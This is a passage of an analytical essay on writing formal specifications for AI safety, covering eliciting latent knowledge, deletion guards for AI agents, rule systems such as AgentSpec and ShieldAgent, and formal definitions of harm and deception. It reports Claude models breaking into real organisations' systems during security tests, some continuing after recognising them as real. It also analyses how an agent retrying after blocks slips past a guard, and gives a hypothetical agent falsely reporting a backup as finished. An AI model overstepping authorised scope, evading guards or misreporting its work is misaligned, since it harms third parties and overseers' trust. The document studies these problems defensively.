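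The assumption makes a much larger difference to the guard. The system takes up to ten pictures and gives up if the guard rejects them all. If the guard rejects 17.9% of pictures and the rejections are independent, this happens about once in 30 million attempts. But if low sun causes the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine, and the plane could give up in nearly 18% of attempts. Giving up is safe, but a taxiing system that did it so often would be useless.

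Two papers from 2025 address parts of the problem. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* builds a separate table for each environment condition. In the fog example, one table for fog and one for clear weather would replace the misleading average of 5%, although errors made in fog could still be related to one another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* checks the model's assumptions against data from new environments, and weakens the safety guarantee if those assumptions look invalid.

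*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) measures the effect of assuming independence between features of one scene, rather than between frames. The method turns uncertain outputs from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 into a set of possible states that should hold 90% of the probability. The experiment added errors that affected several features at once. Under heavy corruption, the single most probable state was right as little as 3.8% of the time, while the set contained the true state in 84% to 98% of cases. However, the set was up to 4.6 times as large as it would have been if the method had used the true correlations. A planner that has to be safe in every state of the set will therefore be more cautious than necessary, which is usually better than being confidently wrong. The errors were synthetic, and the experiment did not estimate how strongly the errors of any real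 model are correlated.

A designer of a braking system could avoid the question by designating the dangerous event directly:

MissRun(e) ≅ in event e, a pedestrian is in view for three consecutive frames and the detector reports none in any of them

Engineers can count such events only in continuous video, since a shuffled set of stills contains no runs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.000125, they would need about 24,000 separate encounters with no MissRun. This requires a lot of driving, but it tests the claim on which the car's safety depends.

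### The diamond and the picture of the diamond

A pedestrian detector's developers can at least label pictures correctly. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems under human control, described a harder case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It contains a world model, a network that learns to predict what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. A thief might take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. A world model good enough to predict the effects of such tricks would probably have some internal state that tracks the diamond and another that tracks the picture. The owner would like to read the first, which amounts to keeping two ground terms apart:

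InVault(t) ≅ at time t the diamond is inside the vault

Shown(t) ≅ at time t the camera shows a diamond

To find the right internal state, developers could train a second network, the reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the world model's internal states. They would get the correct answers from people who watch the footage. Two quite different reporters would fit such training data:

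| Situation | Person's label | Reporter that tracks the diamond | Reporter that tracks the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, camera working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, photograph in front of the camera | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

The reporters agree in the first two situations, so no number of examples of that kind can favour either one. In the third, training would favour the wrong reporter, because its answer matches the person's mistake. The indicator light at Three Mile Island also tracked a sign of the phenomenon, but engineers could trace its wiring, whereas nobody has a diagram that labels the states of a large network.

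Christiano and colleagues proposed several ways to favour the reporter that tracks the diamond, such as penalising reporters that are complex or slow to compute. For each one, they found a conceivable case in which it would fail. Their standard was strict, since they wanted a method that works even in the worst case. A method that failed only in contrived cases could still be useful, but it is hard to know in advance which cases are contrived.

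The world model may also contain nothing that corresponds neatly to a diamond. Peter de Blanc raised a version of this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's goal may refer to things in its model of the world, which de Blanc calls its ontology. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer refer to anything. An agent that values diamonds but whose new model contains only atoms has to work out which arrangements of atoms count as diamonds. For small models with finitely many states, de Blanc looked for maps between the old and new states that make the two models behave as similarly as possible, then used those maps to translate the goal into the new model.

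This is a reasonable start, but it relies on structure alone, so Newman's objection to Russell applies. If two states behave alike in the model, comparing their behaviour cannot show which one the goal was about. A written designation doesn't have this weakness. The rule for InVault mentions a diamond and a vault but no part of any model, so it means the same to the owner after the machine's model has changed. Somebody still has to find the new internal state that corresponds to InVault and check the connection, and there will be new hard cases, such as a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms a few at a time.

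Experiments on language models have run into the same ambiguity. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's internal vectors that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one, as a measure of truth should. They used no human labels, and the direction they found often predicted the correct answers. But in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the same condition. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each text, the method often found a direction that distinguished those words instead of true and false answers. The consistency condition, itself a formula, did not determine what the direction stood for.

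Labels help when researchers can get them. Alex Mallen and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), trained language models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Simple classifiers on the models' internal vectors could still recover much of the correct information. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the errors themselves. As of 2026, no published method seems to guarantee that a reporter tracks the diamond rather than the picture when people cannot check the answer.

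## Writing formal rules for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so the text it produces can run commands, edit files and send messages. A company that lets an agent work on its servers may want a rule that no agent deletes production data without a person's prior approval. Production data is the data a live service uses, not the copies developers use for testing. A short program could enforce a rule like this, but whether it enforces the rule the company intended depends on what "delete", "production" and "approval" stand for.

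### Three designations and five hard cases

The writer first has to decide what to count. If the rule were about whole databases, one approval to remove ten old rows would also cover the removal of everything else. It is better to count records, where a record is a file or one row of a database table:

Delete(x, d, t) ≅ at time t, because of something agent x did, users can no longer read any of what record d held

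Production(d, t) ≅ at time t or in the 30 days before it, a service that people outside its own team use has relied on record d

Approve(p, d, t) ≅ at time t, person p, whom the owner of record d has named as an approver, agrees to its deletion after reading a request that lists it

The rule is then

∀x, d, t ((Delete(x, d, t) ∧ Production(d, t)) ⇒ ∃p, s (Approve(p, d, s) ∧ s < t))

In words, if an agent deletes a production record, a named approver agreed to that deletion beforehand. An agent that corrects a customer's phone number has not deleted anything, because the rest of the row is still readable. Without the 30-day condition, an agent could switch the service to an empty database and then delete the old one without approval, because it would no longer be in production. Approve requires both that p has the standing to approve and that p agreed to this deletion. People often say "authorised"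 without distinguishing the two. If somebody restored the record from a backup, the old approval would also cover a second deletion, so a company that often restores data could add a time limit on approvals.

| Case | Ruling | What software sees |
|---|---|---|
| The agent overwrites a file with nothing | Deletion, because none of the contents are left to read | A write command |
| On Monday the agent schedules a deletion for Friday | Deletion on Friday by this agent | A scheduling command on Monday |
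| A database labelled "test" serves customers | Production | The label "test" |
| Another agent approves the request | No approval, because p must be a person | An entry in the approval log |
| A person clicks "approve" without reading | No approval | An entry in the approval log |

Under the second ruling, an unapproved deletion breaks the rule on Friday, by which time the agent may have finished its work. To prevent the violation, the software has to block the scheduling command on Monday. The zoo's machine likewise had to act before the push because it could not control the entry directly.

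The last ruling is clear but hard to apply, since nobody can see whether a person has read something. The company could instead require approvers to type how many records will be deleted and which service uses them. Two observers will agree on whether an approver typed the right number. Typing it may not show that the approver understood the request, but the company can test whether it does by occasionally sending a request that nobody should approve.

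### The command and its effect

Suppose a program called the guard stands between the agent and the storage system. It shares three kinds of phenomena with its environment: the agent's commands, the labels on databases and the entries in the approval log. It can check all of these exactly. Its specification could be that it never passes a delete command for a record in a database labelled "production" unless the log already holds an approval for that record.

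The rule, however, is about lost records, live services and people who agree. Three environment assertions connect the two:

- **E1.** An agent deletes a record only by a delete command that names the record and passes through the guard.
- **E2.** When an agent gives a delete command for a record that will be in production when it disappears, the record's database has the label "production".
- **E3.** Every entry in the approval log comes from a named approver who read the request.

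If an agent deletes a production record, then by E1 the guard passed a delete command for it. By E2 the database had the label, so by the specification the log already held an approval. By E3 that approval was real, and it came before the command and therefore before the deletion.

Each hard case refutes one of the assertions. Overwriting a file refutes E1, and so does scheduling, if the guard doesn't count a scheduling command as a delete command. The mislabelled database refutes E2, and the other agent and the careless approver refute E3. The guard meets its specification in all five cases.

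A developer could avoid the assertions by letting Delete stand for the command, Production for the label and Approve for the log entry. The guard's code would then guarantee the rule, and any programmer could confirm that. Such a proof helps find bugs in the guard, but it doesn't show that customers' records are safe. It is better to have separate terms for the real-world phenomena and for the commands, labels and log entries, as with the lift's position and its sensor.

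The assertions need to hold in only one direction. Wrongly labelling a test database "production" only leads to an unnecessary request. A company can therefore make E2 more reliable by labelling every database "production" until a person changes the label. The guard can also keep a list of harmless commands and treat every other command as a deletion. Both measures give people more requests to read, which makes E3 less likely to hold.

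### Rules whose terms are programs

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a language for rules of this kind. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check, and an action to take if all the conditions are true. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the action is "user_inspection", which pauses the agent until the user decides whether to continue. The deletion rule would fit this form easily.

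The conditions are small functions, typically in Python, that return true or false. The one closest to deletion, is_destructive_cmd, is described only as meaning that the command is destructive, with "rm", the Unix command for removing files, as an example. A developer who wants to catch deletions can write a function that searches the agent's code for such a command. This defines the term exactly, but the claim that the function identifies every deletion is E1 again. An agent that empties a file without using a listed command refutes that claim.

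Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on 25 kinds of risky instruction, with 30 tests of each. By the counts in their results, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run. In two categories the rules flagged nothing, and the researchers found that the agent's programs did not contain the fault it had been told to introduce. Excluding the 58 programs in those categories, the rules flagged 91%. For "Delete sensitive files", the agent refused all 30 instructions and ran no code, so this category did not test the rules.

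The researchers also acted as the user. They examined each flagged program and approved 58 as harmless. A user who is busy with other work may be less careful, so the experiment gives little evidence about E3.

When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87.26% of the risky code. They missed some of the rest because the model had treated only the files and directories named in its examples as sensitive. A hand-written rule for a household robot lists what is safe instead. It stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that is not on a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants, so it protects a laptop even if nobody thought of laptops. A model-written rule was too strict and banned pouring altogether. Wang and colleagues recommend stating requirements more precisely, and this advice applies to recognition rules too.

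### A deletion rule extracted from a handbook

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) derives its rules from policy documents. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracts the terms and rules, gives each term a one-line description, and revises terms until they are "observable" and either true or false at each step. Describing terms this way is closer to Jackson's practice than giving only a function name.

For example, a rule in the handbook of the software company GitLab forbids deletion if the data is confidential and the user is not authorised. The list of terms describes user_authorized as "The user has authorized to perform actions on the data", but the rule uses is_authorized_user. The first name suggests a user who has given permission, and the second a user who holds it. An employee with access to a database holds permission but may never have agreed to this deletion. The mismatch may be only a slip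 in the figure, but the rule depends on this distinction. A reviewer who checked that every term has a recognition rule would find the mismatch at once.

The other descriptions also need correcting. The entry for "Confidential Information" describes unauthorised access to protected data, which is an act, not a kind of information. The description of delete_data has the user deleting the data, although the rule is meant to govern an agent.

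Chen and colleagues measure how similar the descriptions of terms are, and treat terms with very similar descriptions as vague. This is a sensible way to find near-duplicates, but it can't find hard cases. The description of "production" might be unlike every other description in a policy and still not settle whether the mislabelled database counts as production.

ShieldAgent searches the agent's history and uses trained models to decide whether each term applies, so it can make errors like those of a camera's detector. Each rule also has a learned weight, because Chen and colleagues expect some extracted rules to be inaccurate. ShieldAgent therefore does not always block an action that breaks a rule. They report that, on their own benchmark, the system identified 90.1% of violated rules and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe cases. When it supervised an agent on GitLab tasks, the share of successful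 tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so nearly half still broke a policy.

### Amazon's variable descriptions

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a feature called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a language model's answers with a company's written policy. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, several language models first translate the question and answer into values for logical variables. A solver, a program that works out whether formulas can be true together, then checks those values against the policy's rules. Suppose an employee writes that she is full-time and has worked at the company for 18 months, and a chatbot answers that she may take parental leave. The translation sets isFullTime to true and tenureMonths to 18. The policy grants leave to full-time staff after 12 months, so the result is VALID. AWS describes the solver's check as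 mathematically sound but warns that the translation may contain errors.

Every variable in an AWS Automated Reasoning policy must have a description of at most 1,024 characters, according to *AutomatedReasoningPolicyDefinitionVariable*. AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends that each one explain what the variable represents, its unit, how users might refer to it and what happens in boundary cases. For example, "How long the employee has worked" is too vague. A better description specifies complete months of continuous employment, with two years converted to 24 months and new hires set to 0.

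These descriptions have the form of designations, and the boundary cases resemble recorded rulings. But much of the text is about how to interpret what people write, such as "Set to true when users mention being 'full-time'". To that extent, the variable represents what the employee says about her contract, and a person who misdescribes her contract will get a VALID answer. The same description also counts working 40 or more hours a week as full-time. If a part-time employee writes that she worked 45 hours last week, one part of the description makes the variable true and the other makes it false.

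This may be acceptable for a help desk, where somebody will check the contract before granting leave, but it would protect data poorly. A description of isProduction in the same style might list "live" and "customer-facing" as signs that the variable is true and "test" as a sign that it is false. The translation would then get the mislabelled database wrong every time.

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives an example of a missing term, in which a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The checks could return VALID if no variable captures whether the note is fake. They only return findings, so the customer's software has to decide whether to block anything.

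AWS reports a confidence score, which is the share of models that gave equivalent translations. A low score can reveal an ambiguous description, but all the models could still classify the mislabelled database as a test database.

Another of AWS's examples presents an assertion as a definition. AWS advises writers to define an intermediate variable, isPremiumMember, with a rule that anyone who has spent over 1,000 and held an account for more than 12 months is a premium member. The rule doesn't exclude anyone else, so the solver cannot prove that a customer who has spent 500 is not a premium member. Similarly, the rule "if a person has approved, the deletion is allowed" would not forbid an unapproved deletion.

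### How accurate the translation is

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (August 2025) claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of this figure. "Up to" suggests that 99% is a best case. The claim is also about correct responses, but a company that relies on the check needs to know how often it accepts incorrect ones.

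Academic results on related tasks are more modest, though they don't test Amazon's product. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating English into a logic for sequences of events, which can express an order such as approval before deletion. The method beat the previous best by 8 to 18 percentage points on unambiguous test sentences. It captured the necessary timing in 83.9% of the sections of driving law tested.

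A solver may not reveal such errors. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) shows a formula in which reversing a "greater than" sign changes the meaning but not the solver's verdict. The parental-leave rule would still be consistent if it required less than 12 months of service instead of more.

Other work from 2026 checks the translation more directly. *FOL-Proof* (2026) certifies a formula only if it is equivalent to at least one reading that a linguistic analysis derives from the sentence, and can abstain. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) exposes ambiguity in a requirement by producing several formal versions that are not equivalent. If one version of the deletion rule required an approval for every record and another required a single approval for everything the agent will ever delete, a manager who saw both could say which was right.

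These methods compare a formula with a sentence. They would not reveal that a database labelled "test" serves customers, because the sentence and the formula contain the same undesignated word. Some systems also leave the hard cases to a model. *VeriGuard* (2025) uses one prompt to have a language model find ambiguities in a user's security specification and another to have it settle them as an arbiter. The result may be reasonable, but the data's owner ought to see it and record it as a ruling. In *PL-Guard* (2026), a model writes the policy's terms in advance, and the system later determines from a request and its reply which of them apply. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) turns an agent's instructions into rules that software can enforce, so the words in those instructions need designations as much as those in a handbook do.

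### Ten actions in five hundred

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a day, of which 10 touch production data. For the guard to ask a person about those 10, a recogniser has to notice them. If it misses each with a probability of 2%, independently of the others, the probability that at least one slips through is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

Over five such days the figure is 64%. Lowering it to 1% a day would require a miss rate of about 0.1%.

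If the recogniser wrongly flags 2% of the other 490 actions, the approvers get about 10 unnecessary requests a day, as many as the real ones. People who find half of the requests pointless may well stop reading them.

Independence is not a safe assumption here, because the agent chooses the 10 actions, and its next choice may depend on whether the guard stopped the last one. The assumption would be fair if somebody drew the actions at random from a large collection. The table is based on the assumption that the agent has 10 jobs to do on production data.

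| How the agent chooses | Probability of at least one slip | Average number of slips |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated methods, one per job | 18% | 0.2 |
| One method for all ten jobs | 2% | 0.2 |
| Up to five unrelated methods per job, until one gets through | 64% | About 1 |
| New methods until one gets through, when one that the guard misses is available | 100% | 10 |

The second row shows that related errors are not always worse. If the agent uses the same method every time, the guard probably catches all 10 actions, but in 2% of cases it misses all 10. In the last two rows, the danger comes from the agent's search. The 2% miss rate applies to a given mixture of actions, and an agent that tries something else after each block shifts that mixture towards actions the guard misses.

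An agent can get around the guard without trying to evade it. Developers want an agent to try another way when a command fails, and unless they also train it to stop when it is refused, it may treat a block as another failed command. A better test would therefore give the agent jobs for which people refuse approval, run it with the guard in place, and count the jobs in which it deletes something anyway.

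### What "in scope" stood for

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that three of its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the company's own account, and says that Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR.

In the tests, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where they could look. But the models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding with the partner that supplied the environments. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. Four were runs of the same test. The six runs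 made up three incidents, and in two of these the model looked for another target after failing to reach the fictional one.

According to Anthropic, the models acted on a false belief that everything they could access was "in-scope". At least three designations could have stood behind that phrase:

Reachable(m) ≅ the model can connect to machine m during the test

Built(m) ≅ the evaluators set up machine m for the test

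Authorised(m) ≅ the owner of machine m has agreed to the test's use of it

In a sealed environment, all three terms apply to the same machines, so nobody has to choose between them. They came apart when the models could reach machines that no evaluator had built and whose owners had agreed to nothing. To treat a reachable machine as part of the exercise, one needs the assertion

∀m (Reachable(m) ⇒ Built(m))

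The statement that there was no internet access amounted to a promise. The statement was false, and neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that until the review.

The false assertion explains only part of what happened. In one test, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website, so the name referred to both. In all four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Elsewhere in its account, Anthropic gives this reason for every run in which a model knew that a system was real and continued. Either way, recognising a system as real did not settle whether it was in scope, because nobody had given the models a rule connecting the two.

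Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, and interpreted later evidence to fit that conclusion. Jackson's readers do something similar when they adjust the meaning of a word to keep a sentence true. In the third incident, an internal research model found that a machine belonged to an account with no connection to the exercise, concluded that the machine was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from the three incidents, which were not a controlled comparison.

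Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That description fits Opus 4.7's case less well than the runs in which a model never learned that its target was real. Anthropic also thinks the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. That is plausible but untested. A list of permitted machines would have left Mythos 5 less room for interpretation, but the model would still have had to apply the list itself.

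Evaluators can take that decision away from the model by having the network refuse any connection to an address not on the list. Software can check this exactly. The remaining assertion is that every address on the list belongs to a machine built for the test, and a person can check that before the run begins.

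## Harm, deception and other contested terms in AI safety specifications

Researchers who want to prove that advanced AI systems are safe have to use words such as "harm" and "deception". Two people who agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about whether those words apply. Terms such as "production" and "approver" are easier to explain, because a company can point to its own servers and staff.

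### What proposals for provable safety ask for

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful AI should run only as code that comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification, on hardware that runs no other code. AI systems would write the code and search for the proof, and a checker a few hundred lines long would verify it. People would need to understand only the checker and the specification.

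Much therefore depends on the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of writing it, with AI helping them notice missing properties. They postpone requirements such as "Don't harm humans" because simpler ones would already prevent much damage. One of their simpler requirements is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. This is easy to specify because the computer can check credentials exactly, but a thief who types a stolen password also presents valid credentials. Tegmark and Omohundro also mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000". A system that required that code would have fully met a specification of this kind.

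*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such proposals. In these, a guaranteed safe AI system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The system's policy π chooses actions based on what the system has observed so far. The world model m gives the probabilities of what happens next for each state and action, or a set of such probabilities when they aren't known precisely. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m), such as the probability that a harmful state never occurs. The verifier computes or bounds that number.

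The framework proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues is close to Jackson's E, S ⊢ R, with the world model as E, the policy in place of S and the specification as R. The specification takes a policy and a model as inputs, so "harm" in it can refer only to states of the model. None of the three components connects those states to injured people. Dalrymple and colleagues are aware of the gap, since they want human experts to audit world models, and they discuss specifications in which trained networks tie the terms to physical states. A list of designations would give the auditors something definite to check.

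Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is hard to specify. If a chatbot must never give harmful advice, proving that it complies requires a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful may depend on facts all over the world. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then somebody needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues also call harm "a vague predicate" because people dispute some cases.

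### Where Safeguarded AI stands

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British programme that Dalrymple designed for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system's output through only after verification.

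ARIA has since cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had come to expect many of the needed abilities to arrive by default. ARIA then moved its applications towards cybersecurity and dropped a planned second phase on physical systems, but allowed the first-phase projects to finish. Nora Ammann took over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. Under her revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme is due to end in late 2027.

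ARIA says it is funding eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a further call, which opened on 4 September 2026 with a first cut-off of 31 October. The call is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will attack each system.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any difficulty in specifying harm. But they mean the programme will mostly prove things about software, where terms such as "packet" and "key" have reliable recognition rules. Ammann still wants specifications that bound the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". She also observes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit.

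### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

The phrase "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual" reflects a line of work that defines harm by comparison. Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson gave a definition of this kind in "Counterfactual harm" (2022). An action harms someone to the extent that they end up worse off than they would have been under a default action:

harm = max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome))

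Here U is the utility of an outcome, a number measuring how good it is. The paper illustrates the need for the definition with two treatments that have the same recovery rate. The version below uses round numbers for 100 patients, 50 of whom would recover without treatment.

Treatment A cures 60 patients and has no effect on the other 40, of whom 20 recover anyway. Treatment B cures 80 and kills 20 through an allergic reaction. The reaction is equally likely whether or not a patient would have recovered untreated, so 10 of those 20 would have recovered without treatment.

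| Out of 100 patients | No treatment | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Die | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Die but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A rule that counts only recoveries gives the treatments equal scores. Under the definition, with recovery worth 1, death worth 0 and no treatment as the default, A harms no one and B harms 10 patients, a difference most people would probably want a doctor to know about.

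Getting this result requires three things that the formula does not contain. The first is a causal model that includes what would otherwise have happened to each patient. A randomised trial would show recovery rates of 50%, 80% and 80%. These are compatible with B killing anywhere from 0 to 20 patients who would otherwise have lived, because the 20 who die under B might all have died anyway, or might all have recovered. Signs of an allergic reaction found after death would show that the drug killed a patient, but not whether the patient would have survived the disease.

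An observer can recognise a dose, a reaction, a recovery and a death, so these can be ground terms, but "would have recovered untreated" can't, because nobody can watch the same patient both with and without treatment. Harm is therefore a defined term, built from these ground terms and a causal model, which is a set of assertions that could be false.

The definition also needs a default action. The next table shows how many patients each choice harms under three defaults, assuming B's allergic reaction is also unrelated to whether A would have worked.

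| Default action | Harmed by no treatment | Harmed by A | Harmed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Treatment A | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment B | 40 | 16 | 0 |

If B is already the hospital's standard treatment, switching to A harms the 16 patients whom A fails and B would have cured. The medical facts are the same in every row. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who withholds a cheap cure harms nobody, a conclusion many people would reject.

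"Do nothing" may be unclear. For an AI that controls an electricity grid, it could mean leaving every switch as it is, handing control to the staff or shutting the controller down. These could affect the city's power supply differently, so the specification needs a recognition rule for the default as well as for the outcomes.

Finally, somebody has to choose the utilities and decide how much harm matters relative to benefit. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the expected harm from the expected utility, and the right value of λ can't be determined from medical evidence. Suppose treatment C cures 90 of every 100 patients and kills the other 10, of whom 5 would have recovered untreated. C scores 0.9 − 0.05λ and A scores 0.8, so a doctor should prefer C if λ is below 2 and A if it is above.

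### A default utility instead of a default action

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different definition in "A Causal Analysis of Harm" (2022). Halpern is also among the authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and an appendix to that paper gives a simplified definition along the same lines. An event harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The actual outcome has a lower utility than a default utility, which represents what is normal in the situation.
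- Some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

The definition now needs a default utility and a list of alternatives instead of a default action, and the modeller chooses both. Suppose the modeller sets the default utility at 0.5, since half of untreated patients recover, and lists no treatment, A and B as the alternatives. A patient who dies under A has utility 0, which is below 0.5, and B would have saved 16 of the 20 who die under A, so A harms 16 patients. A would likewise have saved 16 of the 20 who die under B, so B also harms 16, and the two treatments no longer differ in harm.

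The modeller can restore the result that A harms nobody and B harms 10 by setting the default utility separately for each patient, at 1 for those who would have recovered untreated and 0 for the rest. But this amounts to reintroducing the default action. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition "an appealing starting point" and concede that using it in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

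These definitions are still useful because they show which questions a writer has to answer before "harm" has an exact meaning, and they let experts compare their answers line by line. But neither definition includes the answers, so a proof that an AI system harms nobody is only as informative as the accompanying account of the default.

### How to recognise a deception

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception formally in "Honesty Is the Best Policy" (2023). In outline, one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other to believe the claim, the claim is false, and the deceiver does not believe it. They define it within a causal game, a model of how several agents' decisions affect one another and what each agent wants.

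Suppose an AI agent reports that a backup finished when it actually failed, and the user believes the report. Whether this is deception depends on why the agent wrote it:

| Why the agent reported success | Does it believe the backup finished? | Is it deception? |
|---|---|---|
| It misread the log | Yes | No |
| It saw the failure and wanted the user to close the task | No | Yes |
| It ends every report with "backup complete" | No | No, because it does not aim at the user's belief |

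The log and the report are identical in all three rows, so an observer needs recognition rules for "believes" and "intends" to tell the cases apart.

Ward and colleagues tie belief to behaviour. Roughly, an agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim is true, and would act differently after observing that it is false. Engineers can test this on software far more easily than on a person, because they can restart the agent from the same point with a different log:

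Believes(a, c, d) ≅ in decision d, agent a acts as it does in reruns that show it c is true, and not as it does in reruns that show it c is false

For the backup, d could be the decision whether to delete the original files. An agent that misread the log will delete them. One that saw the failure will probably keep them, unless it does not care about them. Language models choose words partly at random, so engineers would need to repeat the test many times. A belief that affects one decision may not affect another, and an agent that notices it is being tested may behave differently. Even so, two laboratories could apply this rule and compare results. They also would not need to find the right internal state, which the proposed reporters for the diamond failed to do.

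Intention is harder to tie to observations. Under the definition Ward and colleagues use, an agent intends an effect if securing that effect was part of its reason for acting. This is well defined in a causal game, which includes a specification of what each agent wants, but a language model has no such specification. Researchers could try to infer a model's goal from its behaviour, but Dalrymple and colleagues report that most sources of data cannot identify a single goal, even in unlimited quantities. If the agent's false report fits both a wish to please the user and a wish to finish quickly, the definition may give different answers about what it intended, depending on which goal researchers assume.

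A developer might do better to ban something simpler:

FalseReport(a, t) ≅ at time t agent a tells a user that a backup finished when the backup program's log says it failed

Software can check this rule exactly if reports follow a fixed format. The rule treats honest mistakes and lies alike, which suits a user who only wants to avoid losing files but not a researcher who wants to know whether the agent is inclined to lie, since a clumsy agent and a dishonest one could make the same number of false reports.

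### Disagreement and doubt

Observers who share all the facts can still disagree about whether someone was harmed, because they disagree about what "harm" should mean. Suppose a patient on treatment B dies of an allergic reaction, and every doctor agrees that the disease would have killed him a week later. His family says that B harmed him, because he lost that week. The hospital says it did not, because he would have died anyway.

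In the other case, the hospital and the family have agreed that a lost week counts as harm. A second patient dies, and the post-mortem doesn't show whether the drug or the disease killed her, so nobody knows whether the drug harmed her even though everyone agrees on what "harm" means.

A writer can use invented cases to find out why people disagree about whether a term such as "harm" applies. The cases stipulate every relevant fact, including facts nobody could find out in practice. If people still give different verdicts, they disagree about the term's meaning. If they agree on the invented cases but not on real ones, they lack evidence or a good enough rule for using it.

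A designation can settle what "harm" means in one specification. For example, a hospital's specification can state that a death counts as harm if it comes at least a day earlier than it otherwise would have. The family and the hospital can then both check whether the specification has been met. Someone with the authority to decide, a vote or a negotiation must still settle whether the hospital ought to care about harm in this sense. If two parties have lasting reasons to read "harm" differently, it is better to define two terms with different names.

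A designation can help only a little when the facts are in doubt. It can specify which evidence examiners should use and allow them to record "undetermined" instead of guessing, but it cannot supply evidence that the post-mortem did not find.

The people who write AI safety specifications acknowledge that part of their problem is political. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally determine the risk criteria. Ammann lists eliciting and combining people's preferences among the programme's open challenges. Designations may make agreement harder in the short run. A committee can easily agree that an AI must not cause "harm" if each member privately assumes a different default, and the agreement may collapse once somebody writes the default down. It's better to discover the disagreement at that stage than after an accident.

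### Proving something narrower

One way round a contested term is to prove a property that does not contain it. Among the applications that Tegmark and Omohundro propose are chips that run only inside a permitted region, and chips that stop unless they keep receiving electronic tokens from a regulator. They also want DNA synthesisers that refuse to work without a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues include a similar case, in which a machine must reject any sequence that "could be used" to make a pathogen or a toxic chemical. Those words cover an enormous range, since a skilled biologist could use many ordinary sequences as a step towards something dangerous. A writer could replace them with a certificate:

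Make(m, s, t) ≅ at time t machine m finishes making a DNA molecule with sequence s

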